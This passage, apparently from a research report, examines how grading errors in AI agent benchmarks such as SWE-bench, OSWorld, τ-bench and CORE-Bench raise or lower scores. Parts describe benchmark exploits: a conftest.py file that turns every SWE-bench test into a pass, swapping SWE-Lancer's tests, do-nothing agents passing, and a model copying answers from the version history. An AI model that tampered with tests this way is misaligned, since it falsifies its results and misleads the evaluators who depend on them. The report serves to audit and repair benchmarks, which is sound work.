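METR also checked a small sample for the opposite error. For the main result, it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch the grader had failed. It then showed them 31 failed patches, covering 27 bugs, and found valid patches for only one bug (3.7%). If an agent passes 60% of tasks and 3.7% of its failures are wrongly graded, its score is about 1.5 points too low. With a sample of 27, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, which would make the score almost 8 points too low. Both figures are well below 24 points,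 so by the maintainers' standard SWE-bench Verified overstated these agents' scores even after allowing for wrongly failed patches.

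## Audits of runs that were marked as failures

METR's check of failed patches covered only 27 bugs. Other teams have re-examined larger sets of failures, on tasks ranging from web browsing to physics research. Because these audits cover only runs marked as failures, their corrections can raise a score but not lower it.

### Failed runs on web and desktop tasks

Dong and colleagues drew 158 runs that had scored zero from public archives that keep the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They spread the sample across the agents or types of application in each archive. They set eight runs aside to work out their labelling rules and audited the other 150. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. The other 93 came from four web-browser benchmarks through AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that experts have labelled.

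Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run as a genuine failure, correct work that the grader had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. For genuine failures, they also diagnosed what the agent did wrong. The models disagreed about the label or the diagnosis in 74 runs. Two groups of people each labelled those runs, plus 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or the other group's. A majority vote settled disagreements. The remaining 46 runs kept the labels the models had agreed on, without human review.

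| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. Most of the failures were real. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same.

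The sources of error differ between benchmarks. WebArena scores partly by matching answers against expected text, and it failed an agent that had correctly picked out five book recommendations from a forum's top posts. OSWorld checks the final state of the machine and sometimes marks a valid alternative solution as a failure. AssistantBench uses the live web, where an agent searching for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in a business application, and the auditors found no scoring errors there. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, though. Zero errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and five in 23 with anything from 10% to 42%.

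The result also depends on who reviews the runs and whether they see screenshots. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, one group of people found wrong verdicts in 20.2% and the other in 13.5%. GPT-5.5 also found 13.5%, and Claude found 7.7%. This set was deliberately hard, so the reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary failures. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 runs in which correct work had been rejected, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. An audit based only on text logs could therefore miss many of the false fails in a computer-use benchmark.

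The audit can't reveal false passes, but its rates show how many points an agent would lose to wrong failures, if the same rates applied to it:

| | Agent that fails 80% of runs | Agent that fails 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work rejected | 8.5 points (5 to 13) | 2.1 points (1 to 3) |
| Broken tasks | 3.7 points (2 to 7) | 0.9 points (0.5 to 2) |
| All wrong verdicts | 12.3 points (8 to 18) | 3.1 points (2 to 4) |

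(The ranges come from the 95% intervals.)

Only the first row clearly belongs in the net error, because a fail on an unsolvable task is a correct verdict.

The figures for the stronger agent are probably too low, because a strong agent produces more correct work that the grader can reject. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct work and never passes bad work. An agent that passes 20% of its runs has lost about 2 points, and about 3% of its failed runs were actually correct. For an agent that passes 80%, the loss is about 9 points, and about 44% of the failed runs were correct. So a false-failure rate measured on one agent doesn't apply to an agent with a very different score.

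### Failures in physics, coding and data work

The tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) come from physicists' own research projects. An agent passes a task only if its numbers satisfy a set of tests and its paper meets essential criteria that a reviewing model checks. The physicists who wrote the 56 tasks read GPT-6 Astra's three runs on each task and reported why it had failed. A team of physics researchers then checked those reports against the records of the runs.

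The team found that 9 of the 143 runs marked as failures (6.3%) should have passed. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, increasing the agent's number of passes by more than a third. The team later repaired faulty tasks and re-ran or regraded the affected runs, and the agent then scored 19.6%, close to the hand-corrected rate. The true number of runs wrongly marked as failures could be somewhat higher, because people who wrote a task may be slow to conclude that it was at fault.

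*SWE-Duel* (2026) reports a similar rate for a narrower group of failures. In its contests, one coding agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent has to repair the bug. In 158 turns, the repairing agent passed all the other tests and failed only the hidden one. Two of the researchers read 50 of these turns and found 45 real misses, 2 ambiguous cases and 3 legitimate repairs, a false-fail rate of 6.0% (95% interval 2.1% to 16.2%). All three legitimate repairs came from two tasks on the same library for login tokens. In one of those tasks, the agent correctly rejected a token that it couldn't verify, but the hidden test required a different error code.

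An over-strict test is most likely to show up in these turns, because the agent got everything else right. The rate across all failures is probably lower.

An unfair test can also lower some agents' scores more than others'. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark that asked the agent to reach a stated score, while the grader required it to exceed that score. Claude and other models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

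The share of faulty tasks can be much larger than the share of failures that were wrongly marked. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses agent failures in automatically graded environments, classified 940 failures and found that 95.0% were substantive and 3.1% were caused by the harness. Yet in a manual check of 20 environments, six had either a wrong expected answer or a formatting requirement that the instructions left unclear. Some graders required exact spacing or a particular order of fields that the agent hadn't been told about. An agent can also fail such a task through its own mistake, in which case the grader's fault doesn't change the result.

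*ELT-Bench-Verified* audits a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, which extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into finished tables. The researchers examined 81 tasks in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced tables that didn't match the expected ones. In 82.7% of these tasks, they found at least one error that was the benchmark's fault. But 55 of the 81 tasks contained errors by both the benchmark and the agent, and the benchmark was at fault for only 33.0% of the 660 mismatched columns.

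The effect on the score was smaller again, because a table passes only if all its columns match. After the corrections, the agent passed 66 of 203 tables instead of 46, raising its score from 22.66% to 32.51%. Those 20 tables are 12.7% of the ones it had originally failed, so treating the 82.7% as the share of wrong failures would overstate the problem more than sixfold.

Most of the gain came from fixing the grader. In a column described as a country's growth rate, for example, the agent had written 0.0441 where the grader expected 4.41, and every other value was off by the same factor of 100. The corrected grader accepts both forms, and changes of this kind were enough for 15 failed tables to pass. The researchers also deleted 30 columns whose expected values no reasonable query could produce. They first tried to replace those values, but three engineers working independently agreed with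 each other only 57.8% of the time on average.

The corrected grader may still reject too many correct answers. Three engineers compared a sample of columns with the expected answers without knowing how either version of the grader had marked them. By majority vote, they judged that 7 of the 15 columns rejected by both versions were equivalent to the expected answers. They agreed with all 15 passes in the sample of columns that both versions accepted. This small sample suggests that false passes are less common than false fails here, although it covers single columns, not whole tables.

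### CORE-Bench: a new scaffold and a corrected grader

On CORE-Bench, most of a strong agent's remaining failures turned out to be grading errors. CORE-Bench is one of nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests many models with standard scaffolds (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the HAL team, attributes Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% to a change of scaffold and corrected grading. Under the original grading, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Corrected grading raised the 78% to 95%, so about two thirds of the increase came from the scaffold and one third from grading.

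Only the second part corrects an error in the score. The 42% score belonged to a different agent, which combined the same model with a less suitable scaffold, and switching scaffolds doesn't show that any of the verdicts behind that score were wrong. Claude Code also doesn't help every model, since Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code.

The grading errors came from how the benchmark set the permitted range for answers. When the HAL team built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times and used the spread of the results to decide how far an agent's answer could deviate. For some papers, all three runs gave exactly the same number, so the permitted range shrank to almost nothing and the grader rejected tiny decimal differences. This is presumably why it rejected 96.12. Other tasks had instructions that a reader could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

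Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the errors, and the HAL team checked them. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists scores of 77.78% before the corrections and 95.5% after, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. The agent's failures fell from 10 to 2, so 8 of the original 10 came from the grader or a broken task.

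This rate is far above those in the other audits, partly because Opus 4.5 had already solved most of the benchmark and few genuine failures were left. A researcher at the company that makes the model also started the check, and had a reason to look for undeserved failures. The HAL team doesn't describe a similar check of the 35 passes, so the 18-point correction, even if well supported, doesn't give the net error. No one knows how many of the failures in the 42% run were marked wrongly. The leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

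### HAL's ungraded conversations

HAL also includes TAU-bench Airline, the benchmark whose grader skipped about half of one agent's conversations. In its tasks, a language model plays the customer. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. Liu traced the gap to the Generalist's ungraded conversations.

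A conversation formally ends only if the agent uses a tool that closes it, such as a transfer to a human agent, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The customer usually didn't send that signal in reply to the Generalist's closing message, so unless the Generalist had transferred the customer, the grader usually didn't run, even if the agent had completed the request. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of the Generalist's. The Generalist's other conversations typically stopped after about nine actions, far below any length limit, so the agents hadn't run out of steps.

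Liu corrected the scores without rerunning the agents, by replaying their saved actions in a copy of the airline's system. Regrading raised the Generalist's score from 0.30 to 0.43 but barely changed Tool-Calling's, so the 13-point gap between them became a tie. The correction varied between models, from 7 points for GPT-4.1 to 20 for o4-mini.

The replay seems fairly reliable. On conversations that HAL had already graded, the replay matched HAL's verdict for 97% of Tool-Calling's runs and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were runs that HAL had passed and the replay failed, so the replay may be slightly too strict.

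But the 0.43 pass rate still relies on the benchmark's lenient rule, and most of the gain came from look-up tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. HAL also warns on its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. Grading every conversation made the comparison between the scaffolds fairer, but it didn't establish how many customers' requests either one actually solved.

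An auditor who relied on the list of actions in HAL's saved records could also conclude that a genuine failure had been wrongly marked. The grader works out the expected result by carrying out the correct actions itself, and the harness saved these actions in the same list as the agent's. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the list showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent hadn't used any tools.

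The HAL team reproduced the problems in October 2026, about five weeks after Liu reported them. The leaderboard still shows the Generalist's original scores but now describes them as a lower bound.

### Why harness bugs mostly lower scores

A run can pass only if the environment starts, the agent's tools respond, the run ends properly and the grader works. If any of these steps breaks, the run usually gets no passing grade, and the harness often stores a missing grade as zero. A false pass requires a more specific bug, such as one that gives the agent access to the answer. Most harness bugs therefore probably lower scores, although nobody has collected enough of them to measure how strong the tendency is.

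The number of ungraded runs limits how much damage they can do. Suppose the recorded pass rate is p, a share g of runs reached the grader, and the harness counted the rest as fails. If every run had been graded, the score would be somewhere between:

p and p + (1 − g)

For HAL's Generalist, that range is 0.30 to 0.79, too wide to be much use. The range is very narrow for *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received a score, so the missing 11 could change the overall pass rate by at most about half a percentage point.

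The real loss is usually smaller than the maximum, because many broken runs would have failed anyway. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same agent on the same tasks with different limits on computing resources. Under strict limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the resources, the rate fell to 2.1%, but the agent's score didn't change measurably, because most of the runs that had crashed weren't on their way to a solution. The score changed measurably only when the agent had still more resources. The makers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to choose limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

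It isn't always clear whether a crash is the harness's fault. Anthropic points out that a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. *FrontierPhysics* counts running out of memory as the agent's failure, and re-runs only attempts that ended because of problems such as a lost machine or an outage at the model's provider. Both rules are defensible, but whether a crash counts as a false fail could depend on which one is used.

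Leaving out ungraded runs can turn an understated score into an overstated one. HAL gave the Generalist a score of 30%, but its grader had run on only 51% of the agent's runs, and the rest were counted as failures. About 59% of the graded runs passed, compared with about 27% of the ungraded runs once Liu graded them. The pass rate across all runs was 43%, so HAL's score was 13 points too low. If HAL had left out the ungraded runs, the score would have been about 16 points too high.

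Some setup errors also help the agent. According to HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the team removed a third scaffold in December 2025 because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The leak should have raised the scaffold's scores, but by how much is unclear. In Liu's reanalysis, this scaffold beat Tool-Calling with five of the nine models and lost with the other four, so differences between the scaffolds may have hidden much of the leak's effect. Regrading old runs with new software can also move scores in either direction, as Liu found on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench.

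## Audits of the tasks and graders themselves

The audits so far start from agents' runs. In another kind of audit, reviewers read each task's instructions, environment and tests, and count the tasks with defects. They often find many, but a defect changes a score only when it changes a verdict. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, for example, most of the failed tables still failed after the researchers corrected the benchmark's errors.

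Suppose a share d of the tasks is defective, and that on those tasks an agent passes a share x and really solves a share y. Then:

net error from the defective tasks = d(x − y)

A defect count gives d but not x or y, which depend on the agent as well as on the defects. If 30% of tasks are defective and an agent passes 50% of those tasks but solves 60%, its score is 3 points too low. An agent that passed all the defective tasks and solved none would score 30 points too high on the same benchmark.

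### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned their two requirements, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by co-author Daniel Kang. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. They then measured how some of these faults affected scores and found both overstated and understated results.

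| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing can pass | 38 points too high | An agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench | Tests try too few kinds of input | 31 points too high | Programs from one earlier project |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, unreliable judge model | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Agents on the benchmark |
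| OSWorld | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low | One agent on 46 browser tasks |

The four figures aren't comparable, because they measure different things.

τ-bench is the customer-service benchmark that HAL lists as TAU-bench. Some of its customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns immediately passes too. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of the 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that prints the whole database in its reply does slightly better still, at 40% and 9.6%.

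For the do-nothing agent, x is 1 and y is 0, so its score is 38 points too high. But the benchmark is meant to measure working agents. If a working agent properly handles 80% of the requests it should refuse, this loophole can add at most 7.6 points. The 38% describes a weakness in the grader, and only an agent that solves none of these tasks can have a score error that large.

The KernelBench figure comes closer to a real score error. In this benchmark, agents write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The grader feeds random numbers to the agent's kernel and a reference version and compares the results. The size of the input and its layout in memory stay the same, so a kernel that breaks on other sizes can pass. For some tasks, even the numbers barely affect the correct answer. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive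 fractions that add up to 1. The mean is always 1 divided by the length of the list, so a kernel could give the right answer without using the numbers in the list.

Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to catch them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The share marked correct fell by 31 percentage points. This drop was measured on real output, but only from one project, and extra tests can only lower a score.

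On WebArena, the reported overstatement is small. One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, and the right answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judge model accepted it. But WebArena's grader also rejects correct work. Dong and colleagues found that it had wrongly failed 5 of 23 failed runs. At that rate, an agent that fails half its runs would lose about 11 points, more than the checklist's largest overstatement. This is weak evidence that WebArena's net error is negative, because it comes from only 23 runs and the two studies used different agents. It is still a reason not to treat the checklist's figure as the net error.

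The OSWorld figure needs the most care. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, and 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser were no longer graded correctly. On one travel site, the grader looked for a page element that had been removed, so it failed agents that had done the task. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. But 13 is 28% of 46, so the score could have dropped that far only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13 tasks. The figure looks more like the share of broken tasks than a measured drop in score. It also covers only the Chrome tasks, a limit that Kang's summary doesn't mention. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so these 13 could lower a score on the full benchmark by at most 3.5 percentage points.

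*UTBoost* found weak tests in about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that these tests inflate scores by only about 2%. Many agents either fail those tasks anyway or write a correct patch.

### Repairs since the checklist

Other teams have since released repaired versions of at least three of the four benchmarks in the table. *WebArena Verified* re-audits all 812 WebArena tasks and replaces loose text matching with stricter comparisons. According to the project's website, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the new version also no longer uses a judge model. These changes address both faults found with the checklist.

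XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified after fixing more than 300 issues, including changes to websites and ambiguous instructions. A later automated audit, described later in this section, still found major issues in 60 of its 369 tasks.

The repairs to τ-bench mostly address a different fault from the one in the checklist. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, re-audited the airline and retail tasks and found contradictory booking policies and missing details, such as which card to charge when a customer with several on file asks to pay with "the credit card." *SABER* describes these defects as a cap on attainable performance, so they lower scores, whereas the do-nothing loophole raises them. HAL now offers the 26 airline tasks without known faults as a separate benchmark. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the faults it removed include answer keys that require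 the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that follows the policy fails those tasks.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has had more than 75 task fixes based on *SABER*'s analysis, according to its project page, *tau2 bench*. The fixes correct wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions and impossible constraints. They don't include a stricter check on requests that the agent should refuse, so an agent may still pass those tasks by doing nothing. If so, the fixes removed errors that lowered scores but left one that raises them, and the net error could have shifted toward overstating scores even though the benchmark improved.

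### What an agent could exploit

The checklist's most extreme result is for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Its tests are stored in a password-protected archive, but replacing the files inside doesn't require the password. An agent could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such weaknesses. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws and write an exploit, a program that gets the highest score it can without attempting the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. BenchJack's exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack also reported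 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

A flaw in SWE-bench's harness lets an agent change every test result to a pass by adding a nine-line file. The harness applies the agent's patch and then runs the tests in the same container. Before running them, it restores the official test files in case the agent has changed them, but it leaves any new files in place. One of those new files can be `conftest.py`, a settings file that the test runner loads automatically.

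In the formula, an agent that used this exploit on every task would have an x near 1 and a y of 0. BenchJack shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often agents behave that way. CAISI searched past logs and found little successful cheating on SWE-bench Verified. Even if nearly every task is open to an exploit, very few of the published passes may come from one.

A model can exploit such flaws in practice, though. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. Counting all of those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of the tasks without copying.

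After one round of patches, almost none of the original exploits worked, but BenchJack found new ones in the patched benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, a problem that small patches can't fix. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger attacker than BenchJack might still find exploits there.

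### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a coding agent to look for every kind of defect, including those that make a task unfairly hard. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.7, at roughly 60 cents per task. It read each task's instructions, files and tests and rated the severity of any issue it found.

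To assign a rating, the auditor imagines giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them would produce something that passes the tests. An issue is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require with some effort. It is major if the instructions leave out details that even an expert could not work out, or if the tests are too narrow, are too broad or check something other than the task described.

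The audit found major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. But the 25.7% isn't a figure for agent benchmarks, because the collection includes many sets of plain questions, and medical and safety benchmarks had major issues in more than 40% of tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use. Together, those two groups come to 16.7%. Individual benchmarks vary much more:

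| Benchmark | Tasks | Major issues | Minor issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 108 | 44 (41%) | 47 (44%) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 60 (16%) | 75 (20%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 (12%) | 142 (19%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 (6%) | 19 (21%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4%) | 36 (7%) |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 114 | 0 (0%) | 5 (4%) |

A major issue can raise or lower a score. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent must run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. The tests connect through a file at a specific location that the instructions don't mention, so most correct setups fail. In a Toolathlon task, the agent must name three researchers who meet certain conditions. The grader checks only two of the three and would accept a different researcher with the same name, so a wrong answer can pass. Each task counts once in the table.

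Human reviewers checked 56 of the auditor's major findings across 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. A second version of the auditor also reads records of past runs. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of a sample of 25 of its major findings on SWE-bench Verified.

It also misses defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs that fixed 21 issues, and the version with run records found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. The two versions often disagree. On average, only 53% of the major findings made with run records were also major findings without them, so the totals depend heavily on what the auditor sees. Even a correct finding shows only that the task has a defect, not that any agent received the wrong verdict because of it.

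### Why scores rise when flagged tasks are removed

To estimate the effect on scores, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. They report that average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which the detailed results show are percentage points. The top SWE-bench Verified entry rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 11.6 points, or nearly 15% in relative terms.

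Those gains depend on removing tasks with minor issues as well as those with major ones. When the researchers removed only the tasks with major issues, the same entry rose to 84.1%, a gain of 4.9 points. The top entry on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 82.2% to 90.8% when they removed both kinds of task, and to 87.7% when they removed only those with major issues. By the auditor's definition, a competent developer can get past a minor issue with some effort, so removing tasks with minor issues probably excludes some that are hard but fair.

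There is also a mechanical reason for scores to rise. Suppose an agent passes a share p of all tasks and a share w of the flagged ones, which make up a share v of the benchmark. Removing them changes its score by:

v(p − w)/(1 − v)

Removing the flagged tasks raises an agent's score whenever the agent does worse on them than on the benchmark as a whole. If an agent passes 80% of 500 tasks but only 40 of the 100 flagged ones, removing those 100 raises its score to 90%, whether they are all broken or all sound but difficult.

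The researchers tested a related objection, that the version of the auditor with run records might simply be labelling failures as defects, since it can see which tasks agents failed. If it were, nearly all of its major findings should be on tasks the agent had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, a noticeable share were on tasks the agent had passed, and that share was often as large as for the version without run records.

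This is reasonable evidence that the auditor isn't just copying the verdicts, but it doesn't rule out the mechanical effect, which requires only that agents pass flagged tasks less often than the rest. The human checks are more useful because they suggest that most of the major findings describe real defects. The gain still isn't an estimate of the net error, because the new score describes a smaller and easier set of tasks, and nobody has checked how many of the removed failures were correct work. Repairing the flagged tasks and rerunning the same agents would give a much better estimate.

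### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of those tasks, the tests required details of the code that the instructions never specified, as with the `get_annotation` function in pylint. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, the problem in one task from SymPy, an algebra library, is described as a function missing one solution to a certain kind of equation, but the original developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks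 had other flaws.

The audit supports a minimum of 82 materially flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4%. The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model had trouble passing them. Tests that reject correct work are one cause of such trouble, so the sample will contain a far larger share of these tasks than the whole benchmark. Applying 59.4% to all 500 tasks would mean 297 were broken, but o3 consistently solved 362.

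The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Any flaws in those tasks are likely to be of a different kind. A test that accepts incomplete fixes makes a task easier to pass, so o3 would tend to solve the task consistently, which would keep it out of the sample. OpenAI's audit is therefore one-sided in much the same way as an audit of failed runs. *SWE-ABS*, which looked for weak tests, strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark.

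OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions, but Wang, Li and colleagues write in the BenchJack paper that OpenAI found tests that incorrect solutions could pass. A reader of that paper would expect the flaws to raise scores, when they mostly lower them.

If none of the 82 flawed tasks could be passed, no agent could score above 83.6%. An agent that scores higher must therefore have passed some flawed tasks, but one that scores lower may have passed some too. The best score at the time of the audit, in February 2026, was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Its closeness to 83.6% doesn't show that progress was slowing because agents had nearly run out of sound tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, an agent that passed them and scored 80.9% would have passed about 373 of the other 418 tasks, or 89%, leaving 45 apparently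 sound tasks to solve.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the broken ceiling

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered all 731 tasks in the public benchmark. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews then assessed those 286. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code and tests investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own views before seeing the automated analysis.

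The review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two, and the company withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. Auto Benchmark Audit found major issues in only 85 of the same 731 tasks, and issues of any severity in 227. The number of broken tasks depends on what reviewers count as broken. Neither of OpenAI's reviews looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected.

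The two reviews also differ on how many of the faults could overstate scores rather than understate them. Both found overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions, all of which can fail an agent that does what the task asks. Both also found tests that check too little, which can pass an agent that hasn't finished the job. The engineers chose this last fault more often than any other in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put it at 4.1%. Weak tests were therefore the main problem in more than a quarter of the broken tasks by the engineers' count, but in only 15% by the agent-assisted review's.

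We can calculate from these counts how many broken tasks the best agent must have passed. The ceilings below are (1 − u)q, with q at its maximum of 1. The best score, 80.3%, is about 587 tasks.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at 80.3%, at least | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |
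| Broken tasks passed if the agent passed 90% of the others | 109 (55%) | 153 (61%) |

The minimum assumes that the agent passed every sound task, which is unlikely, so the true number is probably well above it.

Weak tests can explain only some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks by one count and 69 by the other. Even if the agent passed all of those tasks, at least 26 or 36 of its passes, depending on the count, were on tasks with some other main fault, where it had to meet requirements that the instructions omitted or got wrong. The agent could have remembered the original fix, found a copy of it or guessed correctly. Reviewers may also have called some tasks broken when a good programmer could have worked out the requirements from the surrounding code.

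Memorization is probably a smaller factor on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI tested models for it in early 2026, it found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. Finding a copy of the fix matters more, as Cursor's experiment showed. But even in Cursor's sealed rerun, Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0%, just above the 72.6% ceiling and about 7 points above the 65.9% one. Weak tests could account for all of that excess only if the agent had also passed every sound task, so some correct guesses or remembered fixes are likely even in the sealed version.

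An agent can pass a broken task by solving it, if it does what the instructions ask and happens to choose the function name that the tests expect. It can also pass with an incomplete fix because the tests are too weak to catch the problem. The ceiling calculation counts both in the same way, so it shows that agents pass many broken tasks but not how many of them they solved.

The two counts therefore leave a wide range for the net error. At a score of 80.3%, the agent failed only 19.7% of tasks, so the score can be at most about 20 points too low, and only if every failed run was correct work on a broken task. If the agent instead passed every broken task without solving any, the score could be 27 points too high by the agent-assisted count or 34 by the engineers' count. Narrowing that range requires checking individual verdicts, both passes and failures, as the company Datacurve has done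 for SWE-Bench Pro.

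## Audits that check passes and failures together

In May 2026, Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro alongside DeepSWE, its own competing coding benchmark. The company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten agent configurations three times on every task, for about 900 runs per benchmark. It then used a language model to review the full record of each run, including the patch, and judge whether the code solved the task. Because the review covered both passes and failures, its results give an estimate of the net error in the scores.

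On SWE-Bench Pro, the judge classed 8.5% of runs as false passes and 24.0% as false fails. On DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

In one of the false fails, the original developers had rewritten a private helper function called `parseRpmQfLine`, while an agent put the same logic directly into the code that needed it. The agent's working patch failed because the tests import the function by name, which the task description never mentions. The false passes include patches that left part of a feature as a stub, which the tests were too weak to detect.

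### What the percentages are shares of

VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. As worded, these are the conditional rates f and m. But the same article reports wrong verdicts in about a third of all runs, which these rates can't produce. The share of wrong verdicts would be (1 − s)f + sm, a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't exceed 24%.

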